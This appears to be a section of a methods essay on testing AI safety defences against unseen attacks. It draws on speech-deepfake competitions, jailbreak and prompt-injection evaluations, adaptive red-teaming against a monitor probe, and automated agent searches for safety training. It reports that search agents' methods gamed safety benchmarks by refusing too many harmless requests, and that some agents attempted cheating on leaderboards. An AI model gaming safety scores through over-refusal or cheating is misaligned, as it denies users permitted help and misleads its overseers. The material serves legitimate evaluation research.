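The longest record of tests on unseen attacks comes from ASVspoof, a series of competitions to detect synthetic speech that could fool voice-based identity checks. *ASVspoof 2015* (Wu, Kinnunen and colleagues, 2015) reports on the first competition. Entrants received examples of five attacks, and the test added five unknown ones. Detectors were scored by equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where the share of fake recordings accepted equals the share of real ones rejected. The average across 16 teams was 3.3% for known attacks and 9.3% for unknown ones.

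The systems also ranked differently on known and unknown attacks. The system with the lowest error on unknown attacks, 2.0%, ranked tenth on known attacks. The system that ranked first on known attacks, with an error of 0.003%, had an error of 5.2% on unknown attacks.

Four of the five unknown attacks used the same vocoder (the component that generates speech) as four of the known ones, so they were closer to variants than to new families. The fifth used no vocoder and pushed some error rates towards 50%, which is no better than guessing. Averaging the error rates across all five attacks hid the high error rates on this one, which mattered most.

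The organisers of the 2019 competition separated varied attacks, which shared a main component with a known attack, from wholly unknown ones. In *ASVspoof 2019*, Nautsch, Wang and colleagues (2021) found that the five best systems did about as well on wholly unknown attacks as on known ones, and that the hardest attack for all five was a varied one. Error did not rise steadily with distance from the known attacks, so the way somebody builds an attack can be a poor guide to how different it looks to a detector.

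The same competition had a separate contest for replay attacks, in which a fraudster records a person's voice and plays it back. The contest used simulated recordings, and the organisers kept a hidden set of real ones. The top five systems had error rates below 0.8% on the simulations and between 20% and 34% on the real recordings. The organisers' simple baseline went from 11% on the simulations to 13% on the real recordings, where it beat all five systems.

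The main shortcut in the 2019 data still worked on unseen attacks. Müller, Dieckmann and colleagues (2021), in *Speech is Silver, Silence is Golden*, noticed that the genuine recordings tended to have longer silences at the beginning and end than the attacks did. A model given only the length of the opening silence had an error rate of 15.1%. Trimming the silences raised the error of an established detector from 3.6% to 15.5%. The shortcut worked on the official test set because the unseen attacks also had unusually short silences.

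According to *Do Layer Rankings Survive Silence Trimming?* (2026), the 2021 competition included hidden test sets without the silences, and the top systems did worse on them. For the next edition, the organisers removed the silences at both ends of every test recording.

*Does Audio Deepfake Detection Generalize?* (2022) tested detectors trained on the 2019 data on fake and genuine clips of public figures from the internet. Error rates typically rose by 200% to 1,000%, and adding the competition's unseen attacks to the training data made no difference. All the competition's speech came from one collection of studio recordings, so the unseen attacks differed from the development data in method but in little else.

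Detectors might do worse on newer fakes because the fakes are better or because they are different. Müller, Evans and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Harder or Different?* by training fresh copies of four detectors on some of the internet clips and testing them on the rest. One original detector's error was 30.3 points higher on the internet clips than on data like its training set. The copy trained on internet clips came within 0.1 points of the original's performance on that familiar data. So the new fakes had different traces but were no harder to detect. Results for the other three detectors were similar. After a failed final test, a safety team can likewise train the defence on part of the held-out family and test it on the rest. If it succeeds, the development attacks were too narrow.

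*ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2024) explains that the organisers of the latest edition used separate attacks for training, development and testing. Yet seven of the sixteen test attacks build on an attack from the development set, for example by adding a filter to it. Again, whether a test attack is related to a development attack doesn't predict how difficult it is. *Unified Shared Encoder in Spoof-Aware Speaker Verification with Hybrid Wavelet Prompt Tuning* (2026) reports an overall error of 3.6%, ranging from 0.5% to 7.7% across attacks. The hardest attack came from a pre-trained version of a speech system that had also produced a development attack, and the two easiest came from systems not used in the training or development data.

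Progress on this benchmark has been fast. *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (2026), a paper from a company that makes detectors, cites an academic leaderboard on which four commercial products have error rates below 1%. Developers can train such products on far more data than the competition allowed, so the training data may include attacks that were new to the competition's entrants. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) warns that competitions of this kind encourage models that rely on the fingerprints of particular attacks, which don't carry over to real use.

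### Attackers who adapt

Many security researchers would object that no fixed set, however far from the development data, can stand in for an adaptive attacker. Matching the test set to the attacks expected in deployment doesn't solve this, since those attacks will depend on the defence. The evidence favours the objection, because defences that withstand fixed attacks often fail against adaptive ones. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), attack success rates against some of the strongest defences reached 50% on a small set of especially vulnerable cases.

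Fixed far sets are still useful because an adaptive attacker can always start with a published attack. The success rate of the best attack in a fixed set is thus a minimum for what such an attacker could achieve. If that rate is high, the team can reject the defence without running an adaptive test. For example, anyone with the right list of public jailbreaks could get about four in ten requests past the early AlphaEvolve probe. A low rate shows only that these particular attacks rarely work.

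Fixed sets are also better for comparing methods, because every method faces the same attacks. The result of an adaptive test depends on the attacker's skill and budget, and a weak attacker can make any defence look strong. Kramár and colleagues built an attacking model that had ten turns to get a request past the monitor and obtain a harmful answer. They told it after each turn whether it had succeeded, but the ten-turn attack worked less well than ten separate first attempts. They therefore simplified the procedure so that Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrites each harmful request once, as part of a story. They call the resulting set "adaptive red teaming", but it is better to treat it as a fixed set from an unseen family.

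Their comparison provides a useful minimum standard for adaptive tests. If a single attempt succeeds with probability q, the chance that at least one of T independent attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − q)ᵀ

If one attempt in five works for a given request, at least one of ten independent attempts will succeed 89% of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁰), so a miss rate per prompt understates the risk from someone who can keep trying. An adaptive attacker that can't beat 89% in ten attempts is making no use of its feedback.

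*RAISED* (2026) handles a failed attack well. It tested its prompt-injection defence with an automated attacker, but the attacker never received a signal it could use to improve. The paper does not count the attack's failure as evidence of robustness, and it limits its claim to injections written without reference to the defended model.

ASVspoof 5 used a helpful compromise between a fixed test set and a live attacker. The organisers trained several stand-in detectors, contributors tuned their fake voices against them, and the organisers froze the results into a test set. A safety team could similarly let attackers adapt to the search's starting method and keep the successful attacks for the final test. These attacks would be harder than published ones and identical for every candidate, but none would target weaknesses specific to the winning method.

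A good rank on a fixed set doesn't guarantee the same rank under adaptive attack. A defence could come first on every fixed set and still have one weakness that an attacker would find within an hour. It makes sense to use far sets to discard narrow methods and then run adaptive attacks on several of those that remain, not just the top one.

Teams should report results in a way that reflects the attacker's freedom to choose among attacks. Wu and colleagues note that fraudsters are likely to concentrate on the attacks that work best, so the error on the most effective attack may be more representative than the average. The final AlphaEvolve probe has an overall test error of only 2.5%, largely because the formula gives so much weight to false alarms on ordinary prompts, but it misses 32% of multi-turn attacks and 28% of red-teaming attacks. A team could use these results to claim that the probe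 missed up to 32% of the attacks in its five test sets, but no result on a fixed set supports the claim that an attacker will succeed at most 32% of the time.

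## Holding out larger models and other model families

Automated searches usually run on small models because every trial takes computing time. In the ten searches by Chen and colleagues, training each of the 1,601 methods took half an hour on one graphics processor, or roughly 800 processor-hours in total. The team also ran searches on models of 32 and 72 billion parameters, each using 96 processors for a week, or about 16,000 processor-hours. Most teams will search on a small model and hope that the winning method also works on a larger one, so they need held-out larger models to test it.

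In that study, a method is a self-contained program that takes a model, trains it and returns the new weights, so applying a method to a new model means running the program again. About three-quarters of the methods build some of their training data from the model's own answers, and they generate that data again for each new model. This lets a method adapt to the new model, but a step that worked on the old model can go wrong on the new one.

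### Four steps away from the search model

| Held-out model | What changes | What can break |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, new seed | Chance events in training | A score that came from a lucky run |
| Larger model, same family | Size, number of layers, sometimes the training recipe | Settings tied to the old size, and steps that rely on the small model's abilities or weaknesses |
| Another developer's model | Training data, prompt format, internal structure | Steps that rely on one family's internals or training history |
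| Production system | All of these, plus the company's own data, software and other training | Any signal the method needs that the company's data don't provide |

A team should test the winning method on new seeds before testing it on a larger model. Only one of the cheating attempts that Chen and colleagues caught reached the top three on a leaderboard, and it was a lucky rerun of a method that already worked well. If a team has scored the winner on a single seed, a lower score on a larger model may only mean that the first score was lucky. Scores from three or more seeds on the original model give a fairer baseline.

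A larger model may be closely related to a small one from the same family. *Athanor* (2026), which describes a system for automated research on model training, reports that the developer of Qwen3 made its small models by distillation, which means training them on the outputs of its larger models. The small models may therefore have inherited some of the larger models' faults. If so, a remedy that works on both has passed an easier test than the difference in size suggests.

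A method can fail on another developer's model because of a detail unrelated to safety. For example, Gemma-2 models cap some of their internal scores, and certain faster software omits the cap, which corrupts training. The best human proposal for deception in the ten-failure study therefore specified slower software. A method without that precaution could fail on Gemma even if it works on other families.

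### Ten methods on larger models

For each of the ten failures, Chen and colleagues reran a leading method on a larger model.

| Failure | Search model | Larger model | Times larger | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Qwen 2B | Qwen 4B | 2 | Same |
| Sycophancy | Qwen 2B | Qwen 4B | 2 | Same |
| Reward hacking | Qwen 2B | Qwen 4B | 2 | Same |
| Hallucination | Llama 3B | Llama 8B | 2.7 | Same |
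| Privacy violation | Phi 3.8B | Phi 14B | 3.7 | Same |
| Deception | Gemma 2B | Gemma 9B | 4.5 | Same |
| Jailbreaks | Phi 3.8B | Olmo 7B | 1.8 | Different |
| Concealing uncertainty | Olmo 7B | Phi 14B | 2 | Different |
| Social bias | Olmo 7B | Phi 14B | 2 | Different |
| Power seeking | Llama 3B | Phi 14B | 4.7 | Different |

The gain on the unseen benchmark persisted for all ten. In the Petri audits, the trained larger models were generally safer than the untrained ones. The study plots these results without giving the values, so they show the direction of the effect more clearly than its size.

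The paper's headline figure of "up to 4.7×" comes from a pair of models from different developers. Between models from the same developer, the largest increase in size is 4.5×. Three of the six same-developer tests use the same two Qwen models, so the study tests four distinct size increases within a family, none beyond 14 billion parameters.

Four tests change size and developer together, so a failed test would not have shown which change was responsible. Each pass means that the method worked despite both changes, though one change could have offset harm done by the other. If the failures were a random sample, passing all six tests would still allow the gain to disappear for 39% of failures on a larger model from the same developer, and passing all four would allow it to disappear for 53% on another developer's model.

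The audits are cleaner evidence than the unseen benchmark, which had already been used for selection. The larger model was newly trained but tested on the same questions, so a method that happened to suit those questions could benefit both in selection and in this test.

The winning deception method shows why some of these transfers are plausible. It asks the model neutral questions, records its answers, and trains it to give the same answers under pressure. It also inserts true or false statements into otherwise identical prompts and trains the model to affirm the true ones and correct the false ones. When applied to a larger model, the method records that model's own answers to the neutral questions, so it needs no list of what the model believes.

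In the jailbreak search, the gain carried over from Phi to Olmo even though the agents' method edited the model's internals. It combined safety training with editing the direction in the model's activations that is linked to refusal. In the sycophancy search, 74% of the methods steered activations, but the larger model tested was also from the Qwen family, so the test provides no evidence about steering in another family.

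A transfer test should also repeat the checks for side effects. For five of the ten failures, the small models' instruction-following scores fell by 9.5 to 12 points. The drop may be smaller or larger on another model, and a safety score doesn't measure it.

### The production trial

Wen and colleagues tried to move one of their agents' better methods into the training of a commercial model, Claude Sonnet 4. On the small models, the method had recovered 0.78 of the performance gap on the chat task. It corrects a weak teacher's labels in four steps:

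1. Ask the untrained student which of two answers is better, using several wordings and both orders, and record how strongly it leans towards one.
2. Estimate how often the teacher is wrong on different kinds of example, using clues such as the teacher's confidence and how steady the student's preference is.
3. Combine the teacher's label with the student's preference by Bayes' rule, which gives a probability that each answer is better.
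4. Train the student on those probabilities, use its new predictions to improve the estimates, and repeat once.

The method needs a student with strong preferences, because one with weak preferences mostly gets the teacher's labels back. Suppose the teacher picks answer A and is right 70% of the time, whichever answer is better. If the student gives B a 90% chance of being better, the odds in favour of A are 7/3 × 10/90, or about 0.26. The probability that A is better is then 21%, so the method reverses the label. If the student gives B only a 55% chance, the odds are 7/3 × 45/55, or about 1.9. The probability that A is better is then 66%, so the method keeps the label.

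Wen and colleagues report that Sonnet's preferences on the production data were too weak to correct the labels meaningfully. Their best configuration improved the held-out score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. They suspect they elicited the preferences poorly, because they only asked for a one-token choice between A and B. They hadn't tried letting the model reason first or comparing the probabilities it gives to whole answers.

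This negative result is useful, but it can't isolate the effect of model size, because the trial also changed the developer, the dataset and the training software. A result within the noise is also consistent with a small real gain. The trial does show that the 0.78 result on small models was a poor forecast of the benefit in production. A team could have measured the student's preferences on the production data before paying for any training, and other teams could do the same for whatever signal their own methods need.

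Wen and colleagues warn that methods can fail to transfer in either direction. Ideas based on reinforcement learning or on learning from examples in the prompt mostly failed on their small models, which weren't capable enough, but might work on larger ones. Conversely, a search on a large model might find a method that relies on the model giving good answers before any training, which a small model can't do. A search on small models can therefore discard the method that would have been best at full size, and no held-out test of the winning method will reveal this. One remedy is to also try a few of the discarded methods on the larger model.

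Searches also keep training runs short. In *Auto-Research Arena* (2026), agents looked for better ways to train small language models, with ten minutes of training per candidate. Several of the programs they found kept their advantage through an hour of training, but not indefinitely. A team that will train the production model for longer should first lengthen the run on the small model, to separate the effect of training time from the effect of model size.

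Searching on the production model avoids the transfer problem. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8. Sonnet tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours, and the best closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model. But the 65% comes from the audit that the search was optimising, so it is a development score, and the solution would still need a held-out test.

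### How much different developers' models share

A team that tests a method on models from five developers may not have tested it on five independent families, because those developers may have trained on much of the same public web text and on the output of the same stronger models. *Athanor* notes that much of the public data for the later stages of training is distilled from such models. Models from two unconnected companies can therefore have the same faults, and a remedy may work on both for the same reason.

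Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) looked for this overlap in models' mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, they took the multiple-choice questions that both models in a pair got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer. Among 71 models on Stanford's HELM leaderboard, pairs agreed 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on a HuggingFace leaderboard, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% at random.

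Random picking gives a low baseline for how often two models agree, because almost every model is prone to certain wrong answers. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) instead estimates each pair's expected agreement from the answers of all the other models.

Kim and colleagues found that, on Helm, sharing a developer was associated with only 2.2 more percentage points of agreement between two models, compared with 13.5 points when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. They also found two models from different companies, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, that gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong. They knew of no public statement that the two were related.

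Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for the fact that two accurate models will often agree simply because both are right. Their measure is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that the two models give the same answer when each picks an option according to its own probabilities. Chance agreement is how often two unrelated models with the same accuracies would agree if they spread their mistakes evenly over the wrong options. If two models are each right 80% of the time on questions with four options, chance agreement is 0.8² + 0.2²/3, or 0.653. If they actually agree 80% of the time, κ is (0.8 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653), or 0.42. A κ of 0 means the models agree as often as expected by chance, and 1 means they always agree.

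Goel and colleagues found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes. They sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model only with others in its band from different developers, so distillation within a company couldn't explain the result. Harder questions accounted for little of the similarity, and a different architecture may not avoid it. If the trend continues, holding out a model from another developer will become a weaker test of generalisation as models improve.

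More recent measurements mostly find that models' errors are somewhat more alike within a family, but also quite similar across families. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Josef Chen, 2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.53 within families and 0.46 across them, for 15 models on a mix of tasks. *Hidden Clones* (Bugaud, 2026) found correlations of 0.67 within families and 0.53 across them, for 17 models that answer questions about images. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), where models estimated unknown quantities, errors were not distinguishably more alike within families than across them.

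Large models' errors also overlap on forecasting questions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found that their errors correlated at 0.74 to 0.82. It suggests overlapping training data, similar training on human feedback and similar architectures as possible causes.

### Counting distinct families

A standard formula turns these correlations into a number of independent models. For k models whose errors have an average correlation of ρ,

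effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) calculates how many independent judges nine models from seven families were equivalent to when they labelled the logical relation between two sentences. Their average correlation was 0.391, so the nine counted as 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18. Adding more models with the same average correlation can't raise the effective number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports an effective number of 3.51 for ten other judges, and found that changing the model family, the prompt style or the training seed didn't remove the shared errors.

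Average correlations between pairs of models can still miss failures that all the models share. Josef Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems, and all the models failed on the same 17 (5.2%). The correlations between pairs predicted that this would happen on a little over 2% of the problems. Seventeen is a small count, but the gap is a reason to treat an effective number of models as optimistic when the concern is a failure common to every model.

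For safety methods, the formula is only a rough guide. It measures whether models make the same mistakes, whereas a transfer test should show whether the same methods work on them. Two models could miss the same chemistry questions and respond differently to honesty training. The discount also applies only to claims about models with a different training history. If the next model will be trained on the same web text and distilled data as today's models, success on today's models is good evidence about it, because they share that history.

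The team can count model families by lineage, grouping models that share a base model, a teacher or most of their later training data. When a developer doesn't disclose this information, the models' answers may help. *One Sequence Is Enough* (2026) tells 51 models apart by the sequences of whole numbers they produce, and given four answers per model, it never confused one developer's models with another's. Such a test could expose a renamed copy, but models that are easy to tell apart can still have the same faults.

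The team then runs the untrained models on the safety benchmark and groups together any that fail on nearly the same prompts. Bugaud recovered much of the family structure of the image models by grouping them on errors alone. Running a dozen methods, good and bad, on every model also helps. If the methods rank almost identically on two models, testing on both adds little to testing on one.

The models in the ten-failure study come from five developers. If each developer counts as one family, a method that passed on all five could still fail on up to 45% of families. With the cross-family correlation of 0.46 from Josef Chen's study, the five are equivalent to only about 1.8 independent families, and the bound rises to about 82%. These adjusted figures are approximate because the bound isn't designed for fractional counts and the correlation comes from other models and tasks. Reporting them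 alongside the count of five is still more honest than reporting that count alone.

### Retuning for a new model

Some settings have no direct equivalent in another model. If a method edits activations at layer 12 of 26, someone has to choose which layer to edit in a model with 42. Learning rates, confidence thresholds and the length of training may also need to change. Retuning is also reasonable when a run has plainly gone wrong, for example if training becomes unstable or the model's behaviour hardly changes. A disappointing safety score alone is not a good enough reason to retune, because repeated retuning will eventually produce a score the team likes.

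Running the program unchanged tests whether the finished method works on a model that nobody has adjusted it for. A pass is strong evidence, but a failure may only mean that the learning rate was wrong. Freezing the components and tuning the settings, as Wen and colleagues did when they moved methods to other tasks, tests whether the recipe works for someone who can measure success on the new model. That is a weaker claim, because it assumes a trustworthy score to tune against. Adding or removing components makes a new method, and the model used to develop it is no longer held out. (The ten-failure study speaks of running the selected method on a larger model, which could describe the program with or without new settings.)

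Tuning also brings back the problem of lucky selection. Suppose a team tries 20 settings on 200 test items, and each score has a standard error of 3.5 points. If the settings are equally good and their errors independent, the top scorer will look about 6.5 points better than it is. The team should tune on separate items, fix the number of settings in advance, and give any rival method the same number of tries. Reporting the score before and after tuning shows how much of the gain depends on tuning.

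A method can include its own rules for adjusting to a model. The human-proposed method for reducing deception picks the best checkpoint using prompts it generates, raises the learning rate if the model has barely changed, and moves the weights back towards the original if its abilities decline. Applying these rules to a new model still counts as a test without retuning, because they were part of the method before anyone saw that model. The agents' winning method for the same failure uses fixed settings instead.

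A held-out test should run a method the way the company could afford to run it on its production model. One of the weak-to-strong methods, which recovered 0.93 of the gap, trains 16 copies of the student with different seeds and combines their predictions. If the company could afford only one copy of a very large model, the test should also use one copy. Likewise, if the company can train the production model only once, it should choose the settings on smaller models, write down the rule for scaling them up, and test that rule on a held-out model of intermediate size without further tuning.

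## Dividing the material between search, selection and final test

The search can't learn from any attack family, dataset or model that a team holds out. This loss matters because searches on narrow material often fail to find methods that work widely. Wen and colleagues advise using several domains in the search and then testing on entirely new datasets. Both pieces of advice are sound, but following both means dividing a short list of families between search and testing.

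### What a narrow search finds

Chen and colleagues repeated their prompt-injection search with a single benchmark, Open-Prompt-Injection, as the score. The winning method closed 70.9% of the headroom on that benchmark, but 2.0% and −11.9% on the two others that the original search had optimised. The original search reached a combined score of 79% on its benchmarks.

A larger version of the experiment, on jailbreaks, used three teams of eight agents. Each team optimised for a different benchmark, and together they trained and scored 453 methods. The median agent's best method closed 69.3% of the headroom in the HarmBench team, 24.2% in the JailbreakBench team and 79.2% in the StrongREJECT team.

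Chen and colleagues then measured each team's winner on three scores it had not optimised: the two other jailbreak benchmarks and the share of harmless prompts that the model answers. For all three teams, the average change from the untrained model was within 0.03 of zero, on a scale from 0 to 1. Individual scores changed more than the averages, since one rose and the other two fell, but no winner improved all three.

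These are only four searches on two kinds of failure. They compare one benchmark with three or more, so they don't show how much a second benchmark would help. Adding variety can also help very little. When Kang and colleagues trained image classifiers on two attacks instead of one, accuracy on unseen attacks hardly changed, perhaps because the two attacks were closely related. The number of families measures the breadth of a search better than the number of benchmarks does.

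### Rewarding breadth

Adding benchmarks helps only if a method can't reach the top of the leaderboard by doing very well on one of them. This is why Chen and colleagues' agents optimised a geometric mean. If a method closes shares c₁ to cₙ of the headroom on n benchmarks, its score is

score = (c₁ × c₂ × … × cₙ)^(1/n)

and the score is zero if any share is zero or negative. The narrow prompt-injection winner would have scored zero on the original set of benchmarks.

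Suppose a method closes 0.80 of the headroom on two benchmarks and 0.05 on a third. Its ordinary average is 0.55, but its geometric mean is 0.32, so it ranks below a method that closes 0.40 on all three. The agents also gain most by improving on the weakest benchmark. Closing another 0.05 there would raise the score from 0.32 to 0.40, while the same improvement on one of the strong benchmarks would add less than 0.01.

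The effect appears in one of the sycophancy searches, where the agents could use only supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers. The winning method closed 37% of the headroom on a benchmark of feedback to users but 1.1% on the ELEPHANT benchmark, and it scored 4.5% overall. When the agents could use any training method, the winner closed 68% and 33% on the same benchmarks and scored 26% overall.

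The plain geometric mean becomes too strict when there are many components. For searches that tackled ten failures at once, Chen and colleagues took the geometric mean over only the k failures that improved and multiplied it by k/10. A method that closes half the headroom on nine failures and none on the tenth then scores 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.45, instead of zero. But if the same method also closed 1% of the headroom on the tenth failure, its score would fall to 0.34, because the mean would now include that 1%. A search could therefore score higher by not improving a failure at all than by improving it slightly.

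Neither formula detects a trick that works on every benchmark. On safety benchmarks, the obvious trick is to refuse more requests. In the narrow jailbreak searches, the methods that Chen and colleagues rejected for refusing too many harmless requests closed 80.1% of the headroom on HarmBench, compared with 28.6% for the methods they accepted. In a search covering ten failures of a 32-billion-parameter model, 69 of the 73 rejected submissions refused too much, and the highest-scoring of them beat the winner on nine of the ten failures.

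The search therefore needs some harmless requests on which refusing lowers the score, and the selection set and final test need their own. Harmless requests are easy to produce, so adding them doesn't use up scarce families.

### Selection and final test

Chen and colleagues' unseen benchmarks served as selection sets, and the Petri audit served as the final test. At least for the seven failures where people had also proposed ideas, the team chose from the top three methods on the leaderboard.

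A short list like this limits the effect of luck. If three candidates are equally good and each score has a standard error of 3.5 points, the highest-scoring one will seem about 3 points better than it is. With 150 candidates, the overestimate would be about 9 points.

The same material can have different roles in different searches. In the ten-failure searches, the agents optimised Petri scores directly, so Petri was part of the development set.

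### Should selection use near or far material?

A selection set can contain either new samples from the families in the search or families that the search never scored. Using new samples would save the far families for the final test.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compared these options for image classifiers that have to work in a new domain, for example on cartoons after training on photographs. They used seven datasets, each with several domains. They hid one domain for the final test, trained on the rest, and repeated this for every domain. For each of nine training algorithms they tried 20 random settings and chose among them in three ways:

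- Near selection picks the setting with the best accuracy on a random fifth of the images from the training domains.
- Far selection leaves out each training domain in turn and picks the setting with the best average accuracy on the missing domain. It then retrains on all the training domains.
- Oracle selection uses images from the hidden test domain. A real team can't do this, but it gives an idea of how much a better choice could gain.

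The table shows the accuracy of ordinary training in the hidden domain. None of the eight more specialised algorithms clearly beat it. The last column is the average without Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which colour predicts the label differently in each domain.

| Selection | All seven datasets | Colored MNIST | Other six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 67.0% | 52.0% | 69.5% |
| Far | 63.8% | 34.2% | 68.7% |
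| Oracle | 68.9% | 58.5% | 70.7% |

Near selection did better on average for all nine algorithms. But for ordinary training, near selection's lead shrinks from 3.2 points to 0.8 when Colored MNIST is left out. Colored MNIST has only two training domains, so far selection had to train each candidate on one and evaluate it on the other. *OoD-Bench* (2021) points out that holding out a domain this way also removes much of the training data. The result is a reason to avoid far selection when there are very few families, but only weak evidence against it in general.

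The oracle results show that letting the final-test family influence selection can change how methods compare. Invariant risk minimisation, an algorithm designed to ignore patterns that change between domains, beat ordinary training on Colored MNIST only when selection had access to the test domain. It scored 70.2% with oracle selection, 11.7 points more than ordinary training, but 51.8% with near selection, slightly less than ordinary training.

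Later work has not settled which selection method is best. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) uses near selection because it leaks no information about the test, but questions whether it is the best guide. The survey *Domain Generalization through Meta-Learning* (2024) warns that results from leaving out one domain depend heavily on which domain is left out.

*Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) reports on models that had to recognise unseen combinations of familiar properties, such as a known shape in a known colour that had never appeared together. Models chosen by near selection scored 9.26 points below the best test accuracy reached during training, and those chosen on a single unseen combination scored 9.97 points below it. The difference between the two methods, 0.71 points, is small compared with either loss.

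The best case for using a selection set far from the training data comes from Rubachev, Lazarev and Babenko (2026), in *On Data Scaling in Tabular ML*. They trained models on tables of up to about ten million rows and tested them under changed conditions. For flight delays, for example, they trained on data from 2016 to 2022 and tested on data from 2024. They chose settings and stopping points using either rows held out from the training years or data from 2023.

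With small training sets, the choice between near and far selection hardly mattered. From around a million rows, near selection could do harm. On flight delays, weather and cooking times, the neural networks chosen this way kept improving on old conditions as the training data grew, but got worse on new ones. With far selection, performance on new conditions generally held steady or improved. The far data in this study suited the test because they came from 2023, between the training years and the test year. A selection set that differed from the training data in some unrelated way might not have helped.

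None of these studies involved an automated search, where near selection is probably less useful because every finalist already scores high on the families used in the search. New samples from those families can expose a lucky score, but not a shortcut that works throughout them. Also, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose among settings of one algorithm, whereas agents produce methods that work in quite different ways and may transfer very differently.

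A team can first use new samples from the search's families to drop finalists whose scores were mostly luck, then use far families to choose among the rest. It is better to select on two families than on one. In *Predicting Brain Responses To Natural Movies With Multimodal LLMs* (2025), choosing models on two sets of recordings instead of one raised the out-of-distribution correlation from 0.204 to 0.209 for a group of five models, and by more for smaller groups. If only one far family is available for selection, the team should use it to reject finalists that clearly fail and give little weight to small differences among the others.

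### An example with ten attack families

Suppose a team has ten attack families and wants to claim that its defence works against new kinds of attack. It is considering three ways to divide the families between search, selection and final test: 9/0/1, 6/1/3 and 4/2/4.

The table shows the results of applying the earlier sampling formulas to the final test, with 300 items per family and the same assumed variation between families. The calculation assumes the families are drawn at random from all those the claim covers.

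| Split | Chance of exposing a method that fails in half of all families | Share of families where the method could still fail after passing every test | 95% interval for the gain over the untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9/0/1 | 50% | 95% | None |
| 6/1/3 | 88% | 63% | ±0.14 |
| 4/2/4 | 94% | 53% | ±0.09 |

The 9/0/1 split, with nine families for search, none for selection and one for the final test, gives the search its best chance of finding a broad method but provides almost no evidence that it has found one. It supports the claim that the defence works against one particular family outside the search and, if the team kept some new samples from each of the nine search families, against those nine as well. With no selection set, the team has to submit the method that scored highest in the search. If it tries several finalists on the tenth family and reports the best, it has used that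 family for selection and no longer has a final test.

With a 6/1/3 split, the team can claim that the defence improves on the untrained model against unfamiliar attacks if the gain exceeds about 14 points. Selection is the weak part because, on one family, the difference between two finalists has a standard error of about 6 points. The team can therefore spot a finalist that fails badly but can't rank two similar ones.

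The 4/2/4 split supports the same kind of claim for gains above about 9 points, and using two selection families reduces the standard error of the difference between finalists to about 4 points. But searching on only four families may produce a worse method, even if the evidence about it is more precise. Suppose a search on nine families finds a defence that works in 80% of new families, and a search on four finds one that works in 60%. The second defence would work in all four test families only 13% of the time. The team would learn that its method was weak, but the other split would have given it a better one.

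Nobody has measured how much worse methods transfer when a search has four families instead of six or nine. Chen and colleagues searched on three to five benchmarks and found methods that transferred, so four families may be enough if they are quite different from each other, but four versions of role-play would not be.

None of the three splits can show that the defence works in most new families. To show this, the defence must pass on at least five test families, which lowers the upper bound on the failing share to 45%. A team that needs to make this claim might choose a 4/1/5 split.

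The team also has to decide which attack families to use for search, selection and the final test. Random assignment suits a claim about attacks like those in these ten families. For a claim about next year's attacks, the team should save the newest families for the final test. Related families should go in the same part of the split, because a final test on a close relative of a search family is closer to the search material than it looks.

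After the final test, a team can add the held-out attacks to the training data of the defence it will deploy. This will often improve the defence, and with a real product there may be no good reason to leave them out. But the test score was measured on the earlier version, and the team should say so.

### Rotating the families

Cross-validation rotates the families so that each one is used in both the search and the test. With ten families, the team can divide them into five pairs. It runs the search on eight families, tests the winning method on the held-out pair, and repeats this until it has held out each pair once.

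The team has to rerun the whole search for each fold, because scores on all the families have already shaped the method that won the earlier search. Each fold also needs an empty leaderboard and forum, and fresh agents without memory files from earlier folds.

Wen and colleagues' weak-to-strong search cost roughly $18,000, so repeating it for five folds would cost about $90,000 and take about 4,000 agent-hours. *OoD-Bench* replaced leave-one-domain-out selection with a fixed far validation set partly to reduce computation, even though each fold only required retraining models, not repeating a search.

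Many teams could afford to repeat a small search for each of five folds. Chen and colleagues paid about $4 per agent-hour in model fees, so five agents working for the full 48 hours cost at most $960. Training 150 methods for half an hour each adds 75 hours on one graphics processor. Five folds would therefore cost less than $5,000 in agent fees, plus the hardware. The week-long searches on larger models used about 16,000 processor-hours each, and most teams could not afford five of them.

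Rotation produces five winners, possibly with very different designs, and none comes from a search on all ten families. Their average result estimates how well methods found by this kind of search carry over to new families. To get a method to use, the team could run a sixth search on all ten families, which would bring the total to about $108,000 at the weak-to-strong price. That method would have no far test of its own, so the team would be relying on the results of the five earlier searches, which had slightly less material.

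The folds are also not fully independent, since any two searches share six of their eight families. The 26% bound for passing on ten families is therefore optimistic here. A bad result on one fold may also come from an unlucky search. When Chen and colleagues repeated a sycophancy search under the same conditions, the results varied by more than the differences between the conditions they were comparing, which were as large as 12 points.

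### A default order of steps

For a team with about ten families and enough money for one search, a reasonable order is:

1. Write down the claim and group the material into families, merging any that share an origin or mechanism.
2. Set aside three families for the final test before anyone runs a search, and store them where the agents can't read them. Choose the rule for passing now.
3. Set aside one or two more for selection.
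4. Give the rest to the search, and score methods by a geometric mean across families. Include harmless requests and checks on the model's other abilities.
5. Keep back two random portions of each search family, one for selection and one for the final test. These are the near sets, and they use up no families.
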